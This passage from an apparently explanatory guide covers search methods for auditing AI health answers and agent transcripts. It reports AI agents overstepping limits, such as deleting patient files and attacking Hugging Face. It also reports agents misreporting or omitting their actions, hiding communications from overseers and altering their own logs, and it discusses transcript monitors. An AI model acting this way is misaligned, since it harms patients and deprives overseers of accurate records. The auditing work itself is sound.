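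Some of those verdicts may have been justified. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages settled the claims, so their results can show that the verdicts disagreed with the labels, but not necessarily that the verdicts were wrong. Still, an auditor who enlarges an evidence collection should expect fewer abstentions and check a sample of the new verdicts by hand.

AVeriTeC's larger fall is harder to interpret. Its small stores contained answers people wrote while checking the claims, whereas the full stores contained raw web pages. Of the 99 claims that cite web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in their store, and hybrid search returned text from every cited page for only six claims. Accuracy still fell by 33 points on the 39 claims with complete stores, so missing pages can't fully explain the fall.

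No controller recovered the loss. Compared with a single hybrid pass, the gate and the ledger changed accuracy by −2 to +3 points and found complete evidence for at most three more claims in each set. In a repeat run designed to reduce random variation, the gate gained one to four points but used more than twice as many model calls.

The tool agent looked more promising on AVeriTeC, where it gained six points, but the margin of error includes zero. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points below the single pass. Its packets also contained complete evidence for fewer claims, even though it searched far more.

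These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system. The study gives an auditor a reason to check where the errors arise before running more searches, but it doesn't show that repeated searching is useless.

### Requiring two judges to agree

A cautious auditor might use two judges and accept a verdict only when they agree. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested this on 2,035 scientific claims, 448 from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact, a set of clinical research claims. Across both sets, 858 claims were supported, 152 were contradicted and 1,025 lacked enough evidence.

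One judge was a language model that read five retrieved sentences together. The other was an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It read the five sentences separately, and the system combined its estimates as follows:

support score = Σ (relevance × support) / Σ (relevance × (support + contradiction))

Relevance is the sentence's hybrid search score. The claim counts as supported if its support score is at least 0.52, and as contradicted if the corresponding contradiction score is at least 0.52. The formula leaves out the neutral estimates so that four irrelevant sentences can't outweigh one decisive sentence.

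But when all five are irrelevant, the small probability that isn't neutral decides the verdict. For one claim without enough evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, yet the support score was 0.551 and the system returned "Support". It gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence.

When the two judges disagreed, the system returned "Not Enough Evidence". The table shows the effect on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the three results.

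| Language model | Alone | With the agreement rule | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.739 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 0.673 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77 | 178 |

The entailment model scored only 0.316 alone, so requiring its agreement mostly discarded good verdicts. A better second model might change the result. Differences between the two datasets may also account for some of the scores, because every contradicted claim comes from SciFact and every claim without enough evidence comes from CliniFact.

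Agreement between models can still help an auditor decide what to read first. Qwen3 and the entailment model agreed on only 31% of claims, but 91% of their shared verdicts were correct, compared with 81% of Qwen3's verdicts overall. The auditor could check a small sample of the agreed verdicts and spend most of the reading time on the rest.

### What "not enough evidence" allows an auditor to say

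After checking the remark about capsules, the auditor can write: "We searched these leaflets and NHS pages with these queries, and the passages we read neither confirm nor contradict the remark." This statement covers only those documents, just as the NotEnoughInfo label in FEVER means only that Wikipedia doesn't have enough information to support or refute the claim.

"Not enough evidence" is also among the least reliable verdicts that automatic systems give. On 100 AVeriTeC development claims, Dharamvaram and Hakak measured an F1 score of 0.22 for this verdict, compared with about 0.65 for both "supported" and "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on claims with that label.

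What the auditor can conclude depends on how the verdict arose:

| What happened | What the auditor can conclude or do |
|---|---|
| A person looked and found nothing on the point in the collection | The collection doesn't settle the claim |
| The search missed a relevant passage | Nothing yet; search again with other queries |
| The search found the passage, but it was left out of the packet | Nothing yet; judge again with that passage |
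| The judge read the passage and abstained | A person must decide whether the inference is acceptable |
| A rule replaced a definite verdict | Report the judge's verdict and have a person review it |

The saved packet and replies are enough to identify the last three cases. Telling the first two apart takes more searching, or a person who knows the documents.

A count of claims marked "not enough evidence" should therefore separate those where the judge abstained from those where a rule replaced the judge's verdict. A pharmacist should review dose claims in both groups, because the 8 g claim would get the same label if the search missed the leaflet.

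## Finding hazardous statements in large collections of AI output

In a hazard search, the auditor knows what kind of harm to look for but not how the AI system worded it. The health assistant might tell a patient to take "two tablets every three hours". With 500 mg paracetamol tablets, that is 8 g a day, but the sentence doesn't mention the total, a unit or the medicine. The auditor starts with several guesses at the wording, then uses the first confirmed hits to make better guesses.

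### Turning a hazard policy into queries

A hazard policy lists the kinds of statement that count as dangerous. "Advice to exceed the maximum dose of a medicine" works better as an entry than "bad medical advice", which is too vague to search for and which two reviewers would judge differently. It works especially well if the policy also says what doesn't count, such as a warning against doing so. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes categories of this kind for OpenAI's content filter. The category for hateful content, for example, exempts text that quotes hate speech to comment on it.

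For keyword search, the auditor turns the policy into a list of medicine names, brands, units and phrases about frequency, and then needs to test each term separately. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) tested a list for finding privileged documents, which a party in a lawsuit may withhold. The list found 94.7% of the privileged documents, but only one in five of the 2.5 million documents it returned was privileged. Nearly a third of the terms had a precision below 1%, and together those terms found just 1.1% of the privileged documents. Dropping such terms can reduce the amount of reading with little loss of recall.

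Expert searchers can badly overestimate how much of the relevant material they have found. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a test in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

For semantic search, the auditor can write example statements that the assistant might plausibly produce. Searching with each example separately is better than averaging their embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with one example at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). An answer that matches the first example exactly has a similarity of 1 with that example but only 0.71 with the average. A vague answer halfway between the two examples has a similarity of 1 with the average, so a search with the average would rank it first.

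A language model can supply more examples. When Markov and colleagues had no real examples of a category, they generated some from a template that varied the narrator, the type of text and the quality of writing. The template also banned the most obvious phrase for the subject, so the model had to find other wordings. An auditor could ask a model for examples of overdose advice that never use the words "dose" or "maximum".

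*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that Akarsu and colleagues tried on financial documents. It uses the embedding of an invented answer as the search query. This makes sense for finding hazardous statements because an invented answer resembles a stored answer more than a line of policy does. The method clearly outperformed a leading embedding model of the time.

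Gao and colleagues expected the embedding to filter out false details, but invented figures distorted the financial search, so the auditor should leave figures out where possible. A model with safety training may also refuse to write dangerous advice, or add a warning that would skew the search towards answers containing warnings.

Once a reviewer has confirmed a few hits, the auditor can search with those real answers instead of invented ones. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) describes such a method, in which a language model judges the retrieved documents and the system uses those judgements to update the query. If the first searches turn up "two tablets every three hours", the auditor can use the embedding of that phrase as a new query and add "every three hours" to the term list.

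Patients' messages are worth searching too. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examines 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and identifies leading questions as something that can make a model agree with the user. A search for messages like "it's fine to take a few extra, isn't it?" would lead the auditor to replies worth checking, even if the reply is only "Yes, that's fine."

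### Continuous active learning

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court orders their client to hand over every document relevant to a dispute. Many use continuous active learning, in which software retrains a classifier on the reviewer's judgements and uses it to choose what the reviewer reads next. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) argues that the same methods suit content moderation, because both tasks need high recall over large amounts of text.

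In Cormack and Grossman's 2015 version, adapted here to the health assistant, the procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor finds one hazardous answer by searching, or writes an invented one, and labels it "relevant".
2. The software adds 100 random answers from the store and temporarily labels them "not relevant". If hazards are rare, nearly all of these labels will be right.
3. The software trains a classifier on these examples and ranks the unread answers.
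4. The reviewer reads the top answer and labels it.
5. The software keeps that label, replaces the 100 random answers with new ones and retrains.
6. Each batch is larger than the last by a tenth, rounded up. The cycle repeats until the reviewer has found enough of the hazardous answers.

The batches start at one answer, then two, then three, and pass 100 in the 31st round. By the end of that round, the reviewer has read 990 answers. The early batches are small so that the classifier can learn from its mistakes before the reviewer has read many poor suggestions. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a setup in which reviewers don't have to wait for retraining, because they keep using the old ranking until the new one is ready.

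Cormack and Grossman's classifier used only the words in each document, but an auditor could also give it the embeddings. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents first, rather than those whose classification is least certain. Earlier research cited in their paper found that this works well when relevant documents are rare, as hazardous statements usually are.

The method can get stuck on one kind of hazard. After a reviewer confirms fifty answers about adults and tablets, the classifier may keep ranking similar answers first and place a dangerous dose of children's syrup far down the list. Starting a separate run for each policy entry would help. Markov and colleagues selected some text for labelling at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Active learning increased the number of undesired examples they captured in rare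 categories by a factor of up to 22.

A language model can also read every document without any training on the reviewer's judgements. The law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI reviewer with an active-learning tool on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry, and reported recall of 88% for the AI and 64% for the older tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two figures were not comparable, because the older tool got credit only for documents that contract lawyers had also accepted. Those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Without that filter, the older tool's recall was 97%, though it had sent reviewers about three-quarters of the collection.

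A version of continuous active learning trained on 2,000 judged documents roughly matched the generative AI. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they are not neutral, and the expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The search was also easier than most hazard searches because 7.3% of the sample was relevant. If only 0.04% of answers were hazardous, a random sample of 2,000 would contain none about 45% of the time, so the auditor would need a hazardous example to start from.

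### Similar topic, opposite advice

A search can find every answer about 8 g of paracetamol but fail to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The table shows the results of running the query "8 g paracetamol" on four answers with the earlier BM25 settings.

| Answer | BM25 score | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| "Never take 8 g of paracetamol a day." | 15.3 | No |
| "An adult can take 8 g of paracetamol a day." | 14.5 | Yes |
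| "Adults must never take 8 g of paracetamol a day." | 14.5 | No |
| "Take two tablets every three hours." | 0 | Yes, for 500 mg paracetamol |

The short warning ranks first only because it is short. Semantic search is unlikely to do much better, since embeddings represent negation poorly. A well-behaved assistant may produce far more warnings than bad advice, so most of the top results could be harmless.

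Language models can make the same mistake when they act as judges. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that models often flagged text as misinformation or hate speech when the text was refuting it. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced the errors. Current models may do better, and an auditor can check by giving the judge a few pairs like those in the table.

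The judge must decide whether the assistant endorses the dangerous act, what the patient would probably do after reading the answer, and how much harm could follow. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, a model rated the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of any safeguards, each from 1 to 7, before giving an overall safety score. Recommending a home remedy for a chronic condition without referring the patient to a doctor counted as high-risk, but recommending a herbal drink for a simple cough did not.

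The judge may not be able to tell from the answer alone whether it is hazardous. The same researchers scored 5,657 conversations twice, the second time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first scored as low-risk were scored as high-risk the second time. The 43 kg patient is such a case, so the judge should also see earlier conversations if the service stores them and the auditor may lawfully use them.

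Human judges disagree too. In the Redgrave data, the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers had accepted. If reviewers miss a third of the hazards they are shown, the audit's recall is only two-thirds, even with a perfect search.

### Thresholds and the workload for 100,000 answers

A classifier gives each answer a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which someone reads it. With N answers, a share h of them hazardous, the number to read is

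N × (h × recall + (1 − h) × false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the classifier flags.

In 2022, Markov and colleagues reported that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. If h were also 0.04%, 40 of the health service's 100,000 answers would contain the hazard. The example below uses invented recall and false alarm rates and assumes that reading each answer takes a minute.

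| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Hazards found | Hazards missed | Answers to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 20 | 20 | 120 | 2 |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 32 | 8 | 1,032 | 17 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 38 | 2 | 5,036 | 84 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 12 more hazards, at 76 minutes each. Lowering it from middle to low finds six more, at about 11 hours each. Spending 11 hours is easier to justify for an answer that could kill a patient who acts on it than for one that recommends a useless vitamin.

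Most of the flagged answers are false alarms because harmless answers are so much more common than hazardous ones. A 5% false-alarm rate would flag 4,998 harmless answers here, so the reviewer would read about 130 of them for every hazard.

An auditor with a fixed amount of time can read from the top of the ranking instead of choosing a threshold. Forty hours would cover 2,400 answers at one minute each. Cormack and Grossman suggest tracking how often new relevant documents turn up, which shows what more reading would gain. Ranking the answers requires a judge that gives graded scores. The generative AI tool in the Redgrave study offered only two practical cut-off points, and Cormack and Grossman saw no principled way to choose between them.

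### Parallel searches and cascades

In a parallel search, keyword and semantic search both run over the whole store, and the auditor reads or judges everything that either one returns. In a cascade, keyword search runs first and a semantic classifier scores only its hits.

Suppose keyword search finds 30 of the 40 hazardous answers and the classifier would recognise 32, with 26 in common. Running both in parallel finds 30 + 32 − 26 = 36. A cascade, which passes only the keyword matches to the classifier, finds 26. Lowering the classifier's threshold could raise the cascade's total to 30 at most, because the other ten answers never reach the classifier. For example, a keyword search that required the name of a medicine would miss "Take two tablets every three hours".

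A keyword stage with excellent recall can still miss many documents in a large collection. The keyword list for privileged documents found 94.7% of them, or about 508,000, and missed about 28,000. If a classifier had been run only on the keyword hits, it could not have recovered any of the missed documents.

A cascade saves computing and reading time, which matters for enormous collections. For 100,000 answers, computing time hardly matters, since even a cross-encoder would need only about an hour and a half per query. A parallel search is the better default at this size, and the auditor can control the reading time by adjusting the classifier's threshold.

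### The cascade in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a cascade to remove text about potentially dangerous biology from a language model's training data, so that the model would never learn it. The main training set had about 410 million documents, and a second set, used in the last stage of training, had 89 million, which was far too much for a slow model to process in full.

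A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, then checked each term again. The researchers kept only terms that were common enough in those papers compared with general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small language model that the team had trained as a classifier. The classifier scored long documents in pieces and flagged a document if any piece scored above the threshold.

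The blocklist caught 8.4% of the main set and 9.4% of the second. The next table shows what share of the second set each version of the filter removed, and how many answers that would be for someone reading 100,000.

| Filter | Share removed | Same share of 100,000 answers | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 9,360 | 156 hours |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4,960 | 83 hours |
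| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 2,020 | 34 hours |

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 for their main experiments because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. This removed more than twice as much as a threshold of 0.5, which may seem the natural choice.

On test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. Recall is probably lower on ordinary web text. The blocklist had already caught all the web documents in the test, so the test couldn't reveal any that it had missed. The other relevant documents were papers like those that had supplied the blocklist's terms, or a model's rewrites of such papers as articles, lectures and exams.

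This cascade is less suitable for auditing outputs. O'Brien and colleagues filtered by topic, so they could remove a paper warning about a pathogen along with one explaining how it spreads, whereas an auditor has to tell warnings from advice. Removing a harmless document mattered little to them, but an auditor spends a minute on each false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues also had thousands of labelled papers to draw terms from. Finally, a model may learn little from the few documents a filter misses, but one missed answer can injure the patient who follows it.

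### Searches of stored conversations

Several recent studies have searched real chatbot conversations for harm, and most of them narrow the collection before a capable judge reads any of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and passed on 110,233, or 7.4%, to the larger Claude Opus 4.5. The most common severe problem, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76 in a collection of 100,000.

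To test the screening, they ran both stages on every conversation in another set of 5,000. The small model's screening would have removed 78.4% of the conversations from the larger model's workload, but also 12.1% of those in which the larger model found a moderate or severe problem or risk factor. The true loss could be larger, because this count omits anything that the larger model also missed. The larger model's severity ratings matched a person's exactly in 74% of 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%.

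*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used embeddings for the first stage. The researchers collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, embedded the first ten exchanges of each, and grouped the conversations by topic. Only the 15,555 conversations in health-related groups went to the safety judge. A question about paracetamol in the eleventh exchange of a conversation about cooking would not have affected the grouping.

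The judge rated between 21% and 26% of the health conversations in each country as high-risk. One researcher read 128 of these and found a specific failure in each, but nobody checked the low-risk conversations for missed hazards. At a similar rate, the health assistant's store would contain more than 20,000 high-risk answers, which would take over 330 hours to read. The auditor could confirm the problem exists from a random sample of a few hundred answers and use search only for the hazards most likely to kill someone.

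Researchers may also exclude conversations before the search begins. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with about a million ChatGPT transcripts and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 from the rest. Sharma and colleagues also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. These exclusions suited the researchers' questions, but an auditor who copied them would miss the French version of the 8 g advice and any dangerous instructions the assistant gave to someone seeking them.

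## Finding agent actions in transcripts

A chatbot can harm someone only through what it writes, so an auditor can look for the harm in its answers. An agent can also cause harm through its actions, and its transcript may record one action several times: as a plan in its reasoning, a command, the computer's response and a sentence in its closing report. These entries differ so much that one query is unlikely to find them all.

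### Which search suits which part

*HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts the transcripts of four agent programs into four kinds of event: user messages, agent messages (with any reasoning the program exposes), tool calls with their arguments, and tool results. This common format lets an auditor run the same search on records from different agents.

Their format leaves out timestamps, but an auditor should keep them to match tool calls against other records, such as a file server's log. METR received transcripts without times for individual actions and had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When the investigators tested their estimates against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

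The table shows invented entries from the office agent that deleted the patient files.

| Part | Entry | Search to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "Nobody has opened the old charts since spring, so they can go." | Semantic |
| Tool call | `mv /srv/patients/2024 /tmp/ws_0412` | Exact |
| Tool call, forty steps later | `rm -rf /tmp/ws_0412` | Exact |
| Tool result | Empty | Exact, for error messages |
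| Closing report | "I tidied the workspace and freed 38 GB." | Semantic |

An exact search for `/srv/patients` finds the first command, which moves the files. That command contains the new location, so a second search, for `ws_0412`, finds the deletion. Semantic search is of little use here because `ws_0412` is an arbitrary name.

Semantic search works better than keyword search on the agent's reasoning. The sentence about old charts doesn't contain "deleted", "patient" or "files", so BM25 scores it 0 for that query, but a semantic search for "got rid of medical records" has a fair chance of finding it. The sentence also gives the agent's reason for deleting the files, which the command doesn't. If the operator kept no reasoning, the auditor has only the commands and the closing report, and "tidied the workspace" is so vague that either method could rank it low.

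It's better to search for suspicious commands and suspicious sentences separately, then group the hits by transcript to find transcripts that contain both. Reciprocal rank fusion works less well here because it ranks a passage higher when it appears in both the keyword and semantic results, but the command and the sentence are separate passages, and each may appear in only one.

### A system that chooses between three searches

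Cai, Ryan and Karie (2025), in *LLMLogAnalyzer*, built a chatbot that answers questions about ordinary computer logs. When a question concerns only part of a log, a language model chooses one of three searches:

- Keyword search returns every log entry that contains a term chosen by the model. In one example, searching for the time "03:28:22" returned eight entries.
- Event search relies on a program that has already grouped entries that differ only in their details. For example, "session closed for user cyrus" and "session closed for user test" count as the same event. A search for one event matched 1,462 entries.
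- Semantic search returns the two most similar chunks of the log, each about 1,024 tokens long.

The researchers asked 16 questions about each of four logs and compared the answers with ones they had prepared. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two sets of answers for questions about filtering and searching. The first two columns show results for their system with a large and a small version of the Llama 3 language model.

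| Log | System, large model | System, small model | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | ChatPDF | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Linux | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Mac | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Windows | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The system did best on all four logs with the large model, but with the small model it did no better than ChatGPT on two of them. Both models had the same searches available, so much of the benefit depends on the model that chooses the search and writes the answer. ChatGPT outscored the system on questions about interpreting the Linux log, 0.61 to 0.47.

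These scores measure how closely an answer resembles the expected one, not what share of the relevant entries each search found. The logs also came from ordinary software, and the models are now old.

Letting a model choose one search is risky in an audit because, if it chooses wrong, the auditor misses everything the other searches would have found. Event search is still worth adopting, because tool calls already name the tool and list its arguments. An auditor can group the calls by tool and form of command, then look at the rare forms first.

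### Reading about a danger and acting on it

Agents read a lot of text about actions they never take, so searching a whole transcript for `rm -rf` also returns any manual or forum post that mentions the command.

Mistaking what an agent read for what it did can have real consequences. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) describe asking an agent to fetch a text file from a researcher's website. The file didn't exist, so the agent widened its search until it had read every text file in the researcher's code repositories. One file contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. Reading it got the agent's OpenAI account blocked, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

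The agent went well beyond its task by collecting those files, but it did not try to make a weapon. An audit should record the overreach and treat the bioweapon requests as text that the agent read.

Feng and colleagues apply this distinction when they label transcripts. If an agent reads a planted instruction to send out a password and refuses, they label the transcript safe. If the agent makes the tool call that would send the password, they label the transcript unsafe, even if the call fails. An auditor can apply a similar rule by searching the arguments of tool calls separately from their results.

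### Planned, attempted, completed and reported actions

Jha and colleagues record whether an agent planned, attempted, executed or reported each unsafe behaviour. For the patient files, the evidence for each of these four stages is in a different place.

| Question | Where to look | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent plan it? | Reasoning | "So they can go" |
| Did it attempt it? | Tool call | `rm -rf /tmp/ws_0412` |
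| Did it succeed? | Tool result, then the drive | An empty result and a missing folder |
| Did it tell the user? | Closing report | Only "tidied the workspace" |

The third row needs the most care because `rm -rf` prints nothing whether it deletes the directory or the directory doesn't exist. The auditor therefore has to check the drive or a backup to confirm that the agent deleted the files. A failed attempt may call for tighter permissions, while a successful one also requires restoring patient records.

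Plans are easy to overcount because an agent can mention an action and then reject it, as in "I could delete the charts, but I should ask first." Semantic search may rank this sentence close to one in which the agent decides to go ahead, so the judge has to tell them apart. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a model's reasoning matches its answer. Its judge faces a similar problem and is instructed to separate options the model explored from what it concluded.

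A search of agents' closing reports alone would miss many unsafe actions, because agents often leave them out. Jha and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated errors such as missing files and blocked web pages. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agents took unsafe actions of medium or high severity, and in half of those runs they didn't report them to the user.

Some reports are also wrong. When a web page was missing, OpenAI's Codex, an agent program running the model GPT-5, made false or unsupported claims in 80 of 120 runs. Three other agent programs running the same model did so in one or two runs out of 120. A language model judged which runs contained such claims, so the counts are approximate. The tests deliberately put obstacles in the agents' way, so unsafe behaviour may be rarer in everyday work.

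### The seven-stage procedure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recommends a seven-stage procedure for analysing transcripts. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* summarises the procedure, and a paper by Dubois and colleagues gives the details. The paper has contributors from UK AISI, METR, RAND, Princeton, Cambridge, CAISI and the software developer Meridian Labs. CAISI added lessons from its own work on models that cheat in tests.

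The procedure was designed mainly for evaluations, but it needs only small changes for an audit. Here it is applied to the office agent:

1. Define the purpose. The health service wants to know whether the agent has deleted anything it should have kept.

2. Organise the transcripts in a database. The paper's example removes incomplete runs at this stage. An auditor should keep them, because a run may have ended early when the agent damaged the system it was working on.

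3. Read some of them. Besides a random sample, the paper suggests runs that hit errors or limits, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Reading only the start and end of some transcripts covers more of them, but it would miss a deletion in the middle.

4. Turn the question into signals that a search can detect. These could include deletion commands, moves out of the patient folders and reasoning about getting rid of records.

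5. Build a scanner, which is the paper's name for any automated check, from a simple text pattern to a language model with instructions. The auditor has to decide whether it will read single tool calls or whole transcripts.

6. Validate the scanner against labels from people who haven't seen its output. The sample should include transcripts it didn't flag.

7. Use the results. The service might restore files at once, or count how often each kind of deletion happened.

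The paper's example is refusals in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The keyword search had missed many refusals, so the researchers replaced it with a language model that read whole transcripts and classified each as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. On 400 labelled samples, the model reached an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals and chose the correct class of the four 99% of the time.

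Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so scores for vaguer behaviour are likely to be lower. Even for refusals, the researchers reviewed the results and found agents that had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of indirect refusal to include them. A validation score measures agreement with the definition in use, so it can be excellent even when the definition leaves something out.

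### Inspect Scout's pattern and model scanners

Inspect Scout is an open-source program that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs for finding agent actions in transcripts. It has a pattern scanner and a model scanner.

Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner* documents the pattern scanner, which counts matches and shows up to 50 characters on either side of each one. It ignores capital letters by default. An auditor can put patterns under labels, such as "deletions" and "patient folders", and get a separate count for each. Several details can produce a misleading result:

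- The scanner treats a pattern as plain text unless the auditor turns on regular expressions. Otherwise `rm.*patients` matches only those exact characters, and the auditor could mistake a count of zero for a clean record.
- A search for "rm" also matches "confirm". The whole-word option prevents this, but regular expressions treat an underscore as part of a word, so a whole-word search for "patients" misses `old_patients_2024`.
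- The auditor has to include tool events in the search. The basic example covers only the agent's messages.
- The search of tool events covers the tool's name, its arguments and its result together, so a match may come from text that the agent only read.

Fifty characters are often too few to show what the agent was doing. *Transect* (2026) describes a system that uses Scout's scanners to turn a long transcript into a navigable account of the agent's activities, with links back to the original entries. An auditor could use the account to find the context of a match, then read the transcript itself.

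The model scanner gives a language model the transcript and a question, such as "Did the agent delete data without permission?" As UK AISI's *Scanners* explains, the answer can be a yes or no, a number, a category or a structured record. The scanner can run during a test or on stored transcripts, and the scanning model can differ from the one being examined. This is useful because, as Dubois and colleagues note, models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

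Some model scanners continue the agent's task instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't in the transcript. Requiring the model to cite the relevant lines reduces these false reports and makes the scanner's reports easier to check. Models can also overlook things in the middle of a long text, so it helps to split long transcripts.

Neither scanner ranks passages by their embeddings. The model scanner can recognise a paraphrase, but it has to read everything it receives, which is expensive for transcripts of millions of tokens. An auditor who can't afford that can use exact and semantic search to choose passages for the model, but passages that both searches miss won't reach it.

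### How METR found the agents behind an attack

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the method of selecting transcripts can matter. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their first task was to get the right transcripts.

OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities agents had used. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

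The later search used a regular expression for the board's location followed by "zz", the letters that began agents' messages, and found 1,196 transcripts. This pattern was a better search term than most signs of an attack because it would appear in the transcript of almost any agent that used the board, whatever the agent was discussing.

The first search already included the board's location as one of its signs. The first set was probably smaller because of how OpenAI applied the signs, perhaps by requiring several at once or searching only some of the runs. An auditor who receives a selection of transcripts should therefore ask for the exact query and the runs it covered, not just a list of search terms.

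A second sample of 100 messages gave the estimate that the combined set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An AI agent searched for each message's author and found the exact tool call behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. The investigators could read a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because some transcripts had gaps or ended early.

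This check can reveal missing transcripts or a date range that is too narrow, but not agents that communicated only outside the board. The investigators therefore had a model read all the transcripts for signs of other channels. It found several, but missed one that the investigators found only when they searched for agents deleting messages. They believe these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

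They ran twelve such sweeps. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed entries that matched a described behaviour, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. One sweep looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. It returned ten hits. Three to six of these were real cases of agents considering a warning, but none of those agents gave one. Reporting only the ten hits could have suggested that several agents had warned a human.

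The models' judgments were also sometimes poor. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model's review stated that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. For a serious finding, a person should read the original entries as well as the model's summary.

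Regular expressions worked less well for sorting the messages by meaning. One set of patterns was meant to find automatic messages that agents had arranged to send after submitting their tasks. It returned 351 entries, but METR expects most to be false positives because the wording doesn't show whether an agent had already submitted its task or had triggered the message by accident.

The report's methodology appendix describes regular expressions, model sweeps and searches by AI agents, but doesn't mention embeddings. The case is therefore good evidence for searching for a string that all the relevant agents share, but not for or against semantic or hybrid search. The investigators used about $400,000 in API credits, which shows how expensive reading everything with a model can be.

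### When an agent can change its own record

An agent can sometimes alter the record of its own actions. METR found altered tool calls in about 7% of its transcripts. All the alterations it found were small tests. A first search for deception missed them, and a later search designed to find them still missed several cases the investigators already knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

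Keyword and semantic searches can find only what is in the transcript. If an agent deleted patient files but the transcript doesn't include the deletion, an exact search for the command will correctly return nothing, and a better embedding model won't help. The auditor can then say that the transcript contains no such command, but not that the agent never ran it.

To go further, the auditor needs a second record that the agent had no permission to change, such as the file server's log or a list of files from last week's backup. The auditor can start from that record and, for each patient file that has disappeared, look for a tool call at about the right time that could have removed it. If there is none, someone else may have deleted the file, or part of the transcript may be missing or altered.

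## Estimating what the search missed

An auditor who has read everything a search returned knows its precision. Recall also depends on how many hazardous answers are in the rest of the store, which nobody has read, so the auditor can only estimate that number. A useful estimate can take as much reading as the search itself.

### Blair and Maron's lawyers

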